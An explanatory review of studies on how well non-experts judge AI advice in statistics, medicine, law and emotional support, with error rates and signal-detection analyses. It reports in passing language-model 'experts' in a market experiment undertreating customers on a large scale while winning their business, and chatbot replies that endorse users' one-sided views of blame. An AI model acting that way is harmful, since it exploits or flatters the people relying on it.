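# How well people judge AI advice outside their own expertise

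## What does it mean to judge advice you could not have produced?

People now ask AI chatbots many of the questions they once asked a doctor, lawyer, programmer or teacher. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. People mostly ask because they lack the knowledge themselves, which also makes it hard for them to check the answer. Researchers in several fields have tried to measure how often non-experts notice a wrong answer, how often they reject a right one, and whether they know how good their judgments are. A non-expert here is anyone without training in the field of the question, such as a surgeon asking about tenancy law.

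A first-year student who runs her first statistical test and gets a p-value of 0.03 might ask a chatbot what it means. The correct answer is that, if there were no real effect, results at least as extreme as hers would turn up 3% of the time. A common wrong answer is that there is a 3% chance that no effect exists. The two answers sound similar, and the wrong one is easier to understand. To tell which is correct, she would already have to know what a p-value is, which is what she asked the chatbot to explain.

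*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) describes a mock exam that 70 students sat in an introductory statistics course in Munich. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote feedback on each answer using the lecturers' solutions. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 items of feedback, and a colleague checked the doubtful ones. They found at least one error in 167 items, or 7%.

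A student would probably spot some of these errors. For example, ten students who correctly gave an amount as 0.3021 euros were told in the feedback that they were wrong and that the true figure was 30 cents. Other errors were much harder to see. The exam had defined one variable as whether or not there were children in the household, but in 30 items the explanation treated it as the number of children. The researchers thought students would miss errors of this sort, but did not test this. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather or very useful.

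Most of the errors were in feedback on exercises that the student had got wrong, which accounted for 137 of the 167 faulty items. Based on the shares that Herklotz and colleagues report, about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right ones. So the feedback was least reliable for students who had just shown that they did not know the material. GPT-4 is an old model and its 7% error rate can't be assumed to hold for current systems, but a student who reads a better model's explanation is in the same position when that explanation is wrong.

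### An older problem than AI

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) traces the difficulty to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one. The best-known modern statement is *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, which gave the condition its name. Hardwig begins with the many things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He does have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe them.

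Hardwig's layman may fall short of the expert in four ways. He has not carried out the inquiry, he lacks the competence to do so and perhaps could never acquire it, he cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and he may not even understand that evidence. Hardwig thinks the layman's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, the members of a culture would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he finds absurd.

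In Hardwig's account, a layman who relies on an expert cannot check the expert's advice. By asking the right questions he might expose a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones, and he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent. Asking other doctors helps, but then he depends on them too. He can also raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can say whether an objection is any good, and he may have to accept that it fails even while it still seems sound to him. The one independent ground Hardwig leaves him for challenging an expert is evidence that the expert is biased or dishonest.

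Educated people face this problem too. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. Goldman thinks Hardwig makes the layperson's trust too blind, and he looks for evidence about the experts themselves that a novice could use. But Goldman's novice also cannot decide whom to believe from his own opinions on the subject.

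Buyers face the same problem with "credence goods," a term the economists Darby and Karni (1973) coined in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot fully assess even after use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with goods that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as clothes, and goods that a buyer can judge by using them, such as wine. A car repair is a credence good because the owner can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new engine or just a turn of a screw.

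Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, identify two conditions behind the 1973 argument: the customer lacks the expertise to assess what is needed, and it is cheaper to have the same firm do both the diagnosis and the work. A chatbot also does both, since it decides what the question calls for and supplies it in the same reply.

Some evidence indicates that buyers who know more fare better. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors' families differ from other families in more than medical knowledge, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

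This work fits AI imperfectly because the economists worry mainly about fraud, where a seller who knows what the customer needs exploits the customer's ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expressly leave aside experts who differ in how well they diagnose, and with chatbots error is the more common worry. But chatbot users, like the economists' buyers, have trouble judging what they are given, and for some kinds of advice the problem is worse than at the garage. A botched repair often leaves a car that won't start, while a student may keep a wrong idea of what a p-value means for years because nothing breaks. Markets cope with the customer's ignorance through warranties, liability and rules that separate the doctor who prescribes from the pharmacist who sells, none of which requires the customer to become a better judge.

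### Four measurements that are easy to confuse

Studies of people and AI advice measure at least four different things, and summaries often run them together under the word "trust".

One of the four questions is whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is the only one about how accurately they judge. To measure this, researchers need answers that experts have already marked, which they show to non-experts without the marks.

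Another is preference, meaning which of two answers people like better or how useful they find one. The 93% in Munich measures preference. Preference may correlate with correctness to some degree, but a clear and friendly explanation can please a reader who doesn't know it is false.

Willingness to act on advice is different from the ability to judge it. In a market experiment in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), each consumer had a problem that was either big or small, but did not know which. Consumers could buy treatment from an expert who did know, or go untreated and keep a small guaranteed payment. When experts were not liable for bad outcomes, consumers approached language-model experts less often than human ones, with one exception. Where consumers could verify which treatment they had received, models that had data from earlier rounds between humans set more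 attractive prices and drew more customers, even though they undertreated them on a large scale.

Stated confidence in a system belongs under the same heading. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), 23 German fifth- and sixth-graders talked to an AI tutor, a language model set up to teach, while they built small programs in Scratch, a visual programming language. A video had warned them that the tutor could be wrong. Afterwards, nine of them (39.1%) trusted its answers always to be correct, although it had missed the error in 61.5% of the 603 turns where there was one to discuss. The group was small and each class had a single lesson, but the children's trust is hard to read as a measure of the tutor's reliability.

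Willingness can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who follows every piece of advice from a system that is right 99 times in 100 will do well without judging any of it. They go wrong only in the one case where the system is wrong. Researchers call following AI advice in such cases overreliance.

Lastly, some studies ask people to guess whether a human or a machine wrote a text, which a reader could do perfectly without knowing whether the text was true. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, human judges guessed better than chance, though their success differed markedly between generations of language model.

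### Catching errors and raising false alarms

Measuring how accurately people judge advice requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers a person rejects or reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers they reject. Neither means much alone, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two. As *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) lays it out, the theory separates sensitivity, how well a judge can tell signal from noise, from bias, the judge's general readiness to report a signal. Let a wrong answer be the signal. Sensitivity is then discrimination: how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones, apart from any general tendency to accept or reject. The usual measure is

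d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A person who catches 40% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones has a d′ of −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.0. Someone who catches 70% and wrongly rejects 31% also has a d′ of about 1.0. The second person looks sharper on catch rate alone, but is only more suspicious. At a d′ of zero, a person rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

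The labels vary between papers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the "hit rate" as the share of correct AI advice that people accept and the "false alarm rate" as the share of incorrect advice that they accept, so the catch rate defined above is one minus that paper's false alarm rate. Its rates also cover only cases in which the person's own first decision differed from the AI's. This method doesn't suit people like the student with the p-value, who had no first decision.

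Calibration is a separate measure of how closely people's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. If someone feels 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and eighty are right, they are well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated person can still be unable to find a single error. For example, if a system is right 95% of the time, a user who is 95% sure of every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

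The cleanest way to compare teaching methods is a randomized trial, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so any later difference beyond chance is due to the treatment. If students chose their own tutor, the keener ones might pick the AI and make it look good. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports such a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had trouble with a mathematics question got either a pre-written hint or a tutoring chat. The platform chose at random whether the chat was led by a human tutor or by LearnLM, a language model tuned for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

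Trials use different tests, so researchers often express results as an effect size in standard deviations (SD). This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores. If one group averages 63 points and the other 60, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of it.

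### What happens to doubt when the AI improves

Tutors in the LearnLM trial counted five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages, about 0.1%, compared with the 7% in Munich. They checked only the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any errors in messages they approved unchanged. Even so, the gap is wide, and its effect on a non-expert's doubts can be calculated.

Suppose that a user reads 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, catches 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones. These rates are invented. Of the 50 wrong answers the user catches 20 and misses 30. Of the 950 right answers the user flags 95. That makes 115 flags, of which 20, or 17%, are correct. Now keep the user exactly the same and change only the AI:

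| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 28 | 42 | 93 | 23% |
| 5% | 20 | 30 | 95 | 17% |
| 1% | 4 | 6 | 99 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.4% |

The user judges equally well in every row. A flag always multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by four (40% divided by 10%), but those odds start lower each time. At 1% wrong, a user who discards every answer flagged as doubtful throws away about 25 right answers for each wrong one, and six wrong answers still get through. As AI improves, users face fewer errors, but the answers they doubt are less likely to be wrong.

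Being more suspicious does not help unless the user also gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A user with the same ability who flags more answers might catch 70% of errors but wrongly flag 31% of right answers. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, that user catches 35 errors and raises about 290 false alarms, so only 11% of the flags are correct. The ability itself would have to improve a great deal. If only 1% of the answers are wrong and the user still catches 40% of errors, half of the flags will be correct only if the user flags no more than 4 of the 990 right answers, which means reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.4%.

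The table's figures hold only if users behave the same way whatever the AI's record, and they may well not. The errors that remain in a better system could also be subtler, which would lower the catch rate. And a user who found that 96 of every 100 doubts were unfounded would have good reason to stop doubting the AI. If they did, they would accept all ten wrong answers.

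## Can patients tell good medical advice from bad?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well non-experts judge medical answers that doctors had rated for accuracy. They took 150 health questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "no" or "maybe". The 56% of answers for which no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe" were classed as high in accuracy, and the other 44% as low.

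The researchers picked 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 of the doctors' replies from HealthTap. In the main experiment, 96 members of an online research panel each read ten questions with one answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid and rated it on several five-point scales. For the scales about what they would do next, they imagined they had asked their own doctor the question.

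| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers, which is roughly a catch rate, and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, which is roughly a false-alarm rate. Together these give a d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, of only about 0.5. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so it could be luck. But in a later experiment, another 100 participants rejected 10% to 14% of the low-accuracy answers and 4% to 5% of the high-accuracy ones, so people probably have some ability to tell good medical advice from bad, though not much.

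Participants were also about as willing to follow the bad advice (average 3.85) as the good (4.00). The differences across all three columns were again not statistically significant.

These results may understate how well the participants judged the advice. An answer could fall into the low-accuracy group with one "yes" and three "maybes". Because "maybe" meant that the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, accepting such an answer was not clearly a mistake.

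The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers they were marking, and this seems to have lowered their scores. When three of the four also marked the doctors' replies, they gave them an average accuracy score of 8.1 out of 9, against 7.0 for the AI answers. Six other physicians, who did not know which was which, gave the doctors' replies 8.2 and the AI answers 8.1. The two groups differed by only 0.1 on the doctors' replies but by 1.1 on the AI answers, so a general difference in standards probably doesn't explain the gap. If the first group was too hard on the AI, some of the "low-accuracy" answers that participants accepted were fine.

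Shekar and colleagues put more weight on the finding that participants rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' replies. Those replies were easy to match, however, because the doctors were typing short answers on a website.

 

Participants found the doctors' replies harder to understand than either kind of AI answer, so participants' ratings may partly reflect how carefully each response was written. One reply, to a football player who asked how to tape his fingers, is full of typing errors.

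In the later experiment, the researchers randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers from 4.10 to 4.55. It had no reliable effect on trust in low-accuracy answers or on people's willingness to follow any of the advice. Another 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did about as well as chance, and were just as confident when wrong as when right.

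### Where the right answer gets lost

Shekar's participants read answers to other people's questions, but someone who consults a chatbot has to describe their own problem and then decide what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this whole process with 1,298 British adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario. Participants imagined that they were the patient. They chose one of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they thought relevant to that choice. Naming at least one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

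The study randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the site of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
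|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's answers would have.

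Some of the loss occurred because users didn't give the models all the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with a gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

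In a scenario based on a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A user who doesn't know that a sudden onset matters has no reason to mention it or to doubt the reply.

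The models made mistakes too. In one conversation, a model gave the user part of an American phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

The rest of the loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. So at best, about half of the users who had seen a relevant condition listed one.

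The clearest evidence about judgment comes from comparing the conditions the models suggested with those users listed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the suggestions would be right about 34% of the time, so the users' own judgment added less than five percentage points.

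This comparison is more direct than the trial's other results because it starts from what the model suggested. A user who describes the symptoms badly gets worse suggestions but can still pick the best of them. The measure is imperfect because users could also list conditions the model never mentioned.

The low share of correct final answers reflects more than poor judgment. The scoring rule did not penalize wrong conditions, so a user who copied out every suggestion would have scored 66% to 73%. Users who tried to be selective lost points, even though the question asked for all relevant conditions. Some may also have kept their answers short because they were paid only £2.25 to think about someone else's symptoms. But the control group had the same pay and scoring and still did better.

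Choosing the right care matters more to a patient than naming the condition. Chatbot users chose correctly in at most 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even a user who described everything to the chatbot and followed its advice would often have chosen the wrong care. On their research group's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That fits the results on naming conditions, but not those on choosing care.

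Participants tended to be more confident in their judgment of a case's urgency when that judgment was correct. But people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had done no better than that group.

Common tests of medical AI would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

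### Newer models, different questions

All three models in the trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A limited search in October 2026 found no repeat of the trial with models from 2025 or 2026, and no published criticism of its design. A *Publisher Correction* from Bean and colleagues only fixed the axis labels on a graph.

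Several newer studies have involved many real users, but they measure other things. In *SymptomAI* (2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app discussed their symptoms with one of five versions of an AI system, assigned at random. Clinicians then assessed the system's lists of possible diagnoses. This design can show whether a model that asks follow-up questions gets better information from people, but not whether people know when the diagnosis is wrong.

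*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. The trial compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians found the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and wanted to use the tool again. These users reported how they felt about the help, but the trial didn't test whether they could spot a bad suggestion.

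*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in which randomly chosen patients got access to a chatbot when they booked an appointment. The researchers worry that chatbots learn in training to be cautious about medication, so patients may arrive with advice that favors diagnostic tests over drugs. A patient who cannot detect this bias could pass it on to the doctor.

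Evidence on judgment is also scarce outside these trials. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* identified ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mostly on people's own reports of what they thought and did. In the experiments among them, people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, but intentions are a poor predictor of what people do at home when they are ill.

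Tests without human users suggest that newer models still leave patients to work out which facts matter. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripted cases that opened with a vague complaint. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the model gave self-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any question.

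One script began with a patient who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can lead to a life-threatening emergency. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. When the researchers instructed the models to ask questions before advising, the models stopped giving early self-care advice in all 12 combinations, but only one asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The models were more careful when the patient opened with chest pain. The demonstration was small, with one run per combination, but it suggests that a patient who makes a serious problem sound harmless may get advice suited to a harmless one.

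Hua and colleagues also cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which, for more than half of emergencies, the system advised being seen within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. Researchers disagree about how much such tests reveal about ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues, from experiments without human participants, that the way researchers pose the questions accounts for part of the failure.

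### What laypeople trust in newer answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) compared lay and expert ratings of more recent models. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answer 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five physicians rated the 90 answers on criteria including accuracy, completeness and potential harm. Ten laypeople rated how trustworthy, actionable and easy to understand the answers were. Neither group knew which model had written each answer.

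| Average rating, out of 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Actionability (laypeople) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Laypeople's trust ratings ranked the models in the same order as physicians' accuracy ratings, but with much smaller gaps. The gaps in laypeople's actionability ratings were at least as wide as those in the physicians' accuracy ratings. Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as showing little separation between models, which fits the trust ratings but not the actionability ratings. Ratings for ease of understanding ran in the opposite direction to accuracy, and laypeople rated the least accurate model the easiest to read.

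Patients usually judge an answer from only one model, so it matters more whether they trust that model's better answers over its worse ones. Laypeople did so to some extent with Gemini, where the correlation between their trust and physician-rated accuracy was 0.47 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's more accurate answers also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand (a correlation of −0.37 between accuracy and ease of understanding).

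These correlations are weak evidence. With 30 answers per model, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.39. The raters, including the physicians, also disagreed a good deal among themselves. Both panels' average scores had a reliability of about 0.5, where 1 would mean no noise, so even if trust matched accuracy perfectly, the measured correlation would be only about 0.5. The Gemini result is close to that limit.

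The laypeople were about 25 on average and half were studying for a bachelor's degree, so they were not typical patients. The survey also asked them whether an answer sounded reliable and believable, which is slightly different from asking whether it was correct. Physicians almost never flagged an invented fact, so there were few blatant errors for the laypeople to find.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an older study in which Zada and colleagues asked experts and non-experts to judge the correctness of 94 ChatGPT-4.0 answers. The answers responded to incomplete questions of the kind people ask when diagnosing themselves. Both groups considered 31% of the answers correct, and agreement between them was 34%. If the 34% covers every kind of agreement, they disagreed about roughly two answers in three. It is unclear from these figures alone whether the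 non-experts were too lenient or too strict.

People with some medical training can benefit much more from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who had a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Most of the students were around their eighth semester, so they may have been better than Bean's participants at recognizing which findings mattered and which suggestions fit. But the two trials also used different cases, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference was due to training.

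## How well do people judge answers on law, code and distress?

Outside medicine, researchers have more often asked people which answers they prefer than tested whether they can spot the bad ones. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) studied preferences for legal advice in *Objection Overruled!*. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions posted to a Reddit forum. ChatGPT-4o and a lawyer who specialised in the relevant area answered each question. Members of the public then read all 18 questions with one answer to each, nine from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

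| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people weren't told the source, they were slightly more willing to act on the AI's advice, and the second experiment confirmed this. When they were told, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

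In a third experiment, 110 other people guessed whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written each answer. They scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a participant given one answer of each kind would pick out the lawyer's about 59% of the time. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people in the first two experiments may have partly sensed which answers came from a machine and preferred them anyway. That's possible, but people in the third experiment did only slightly better than guessing, so those in the first two can't have sensed much.

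None of these numbers measure how accurately people judge legal advice, because nobody checked whether the advice was correct. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future studies have legal experts check the advice. If ChatGPT's advice was better than the lawyers', participants were right to prefer it.

The published examples suggest that ChatGPT's legal advice was sometimes wrong. One person's council had refused permission for a colored metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council to avoid fines. A lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or color, unless the property is listed or in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right, a person who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

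Another question mentioned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained that instead. A layperson who had supplied the wrong name would have no reason to find ChatGPT's answer odd.

It isn't clear why people preferred the AI's advice. It was shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, against 170) but scored as harder to read on a standard index, so the preference can't simply be due to plainer writing. Schneiders and colleagues wonder whether people mistook complicated language for good advice, but did not test this.

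### When the legal answer is wrong

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether 450 people would catch wrong legal answers. Under European Union law, users who report illegal posts to online platforms have to explain why the posts are illegal. Participants looked through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, and had to choose the provision that applied.

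One group had no AI help, another saw a single AI suggestion with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Everyone who had AI help received correct help for one of the illegal posts and incorrect help for the other. Some of the errors were close to the right answer, such as suggesting the provision on incitement for a case of hate speech, while others were too broad or unrelated to the post.

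When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. When the AI was right, the single suggestion led to faster decisions. But the single suggestion did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports compared with having no help, and sometimes made them worse. So how well non-experts resist a wrong legal answer depends partly on how it is presented. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that presentation also matters for factual questions, where explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, right or wrong.

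Most people who ask a chatbot about a legal problem get one answer with a confident explanation, and many may not check it. For *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit posts from people who had used AI on their own legal matters. In about 17% of the posts, the user described checking the answer against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In about 20%, the user asked a Reddit community about the AI's advice before acting on it. Most posts mentioned neither. Some users may have checked without saying so, and people who post about legal problems on Reddit may not be typical.

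Owens and colleagues argue that users can't tell whether the advice is legally correct, so they judge it by whether it sounds like a lawyer's, whether it is specific and reassuring, and whether several models agree. Fifteen of the posts described comparing models, and one user had them "argue with each other".

Comparing models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 cases on Indian contract law to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI. On basic questions about how contracts are formed, the three were right 80% to 100% of the time. Ten cases concerned a 2018 amendment under which courts, which previously had a choice, should normally order a party to carry out a contract. ChatGPT got 70% of these right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%.

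The systems also rated their own confidence out of 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in nine and ChatGPT in four. The instructions to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict may have inflated these figures. John and colleagues suspect that the systems relied on the many judgments that predate the amendment. If so, a user who asked three chatbots might get the same outdated answer from each and feel reassured.

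Even lawyers have to work to find some errors. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking AI research tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tools might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that does not support it. The defender discovered this by reading the case, which a layperson might not know how to find or interpret.

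*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer ask questions in ways that make errors more likely, and that they are the least able to notice those errors, especially when the answer fits a theory they already held. The paper doesn't measure either effect, but the first claim resembles a finding from Bean's medical trial, where users left out symptoms that mattered.

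### Comfort and agreement

A wrong answer is harder to define when someone is upset. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) therefore examined what a reply does rather than whether it is correct. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model replied to each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

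Working with a clinical psychologist, the researchers defined nine behaviors, which fell into three groups:

- **Soothe** means comforting the person, as in "it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated."
- **Reframe** means offering another way to see the situation, as in "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?"
- **Endorse** means agreeing with the person's view of what happened or who is to blame, as in "They clearly don't respect you."

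Endorsing can be a problem because the model has only one side of the story and no way to check what the other person was thinking. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsing isn't always a mistake, because some people have been treated unfairly. The friend and the therapist soothed more than the model did without instructions. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

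Two annotators from a university counseling program then looked for these behaviors in 60 of the replies. Ninety-four members of the public did the same with a simplified version of the rubric. Each read one post and its three replies, and about three people rated each reply. The table compares the public's majority vote with the trained annotators' judgments where both annotators agreed. The last column gives the public's discrimination (d′), calculated here from the reported percentages.

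| | Detected when present | Reported when absent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Reframe | 67% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% | 1.3 |

Chi and colleagues stress that laypeople missed 40% of the endorsements (12 of 30), and conclude that endorsements are especially hard for users to see. The d′ values suggest instead that laypeople were about equally good at detecting all three kinds of behavior, but much less ready to say that a reply endorsed someone's view than that it soothed them. With only 30 endorsements, though, the true detection rate for endorsements could be from about 42% to 75%.

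These figures come from a majority vote, so a single user judging a reply would probably do worse than they suggest. Individual laypeople barely agreed about endorsement, with a reliability of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The trained annotators also found endorsement hard to judge. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.80 for Soothe but only 0.40 for Endorse. The laypeople's average ratings for Endorse agreed with the annotators' average at 0.41, about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. This comparison favors the laypeople, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings.

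Two AI models that had not written the replies, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, came closer. Their agreement with the annotators' average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 across the three groups of behavior. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI judges outperformed the human experts, because an average is easier to agree with than a single person. AI judges may also share blind spots with the AI whose text they judge.

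Laypeople found all three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the replies without instructions averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that asking users what they like will not show how much a model endorses their views. But the friend's replies asserted the user's view of other people's motives or of the future only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's, and agreed about blame only 7 points more often. Even a rater who noticed and disliked every endorsement might have given the two similar average ratings. Comparing the ratings of replies that endorse the user's view with those of replies that don't would be more informative.

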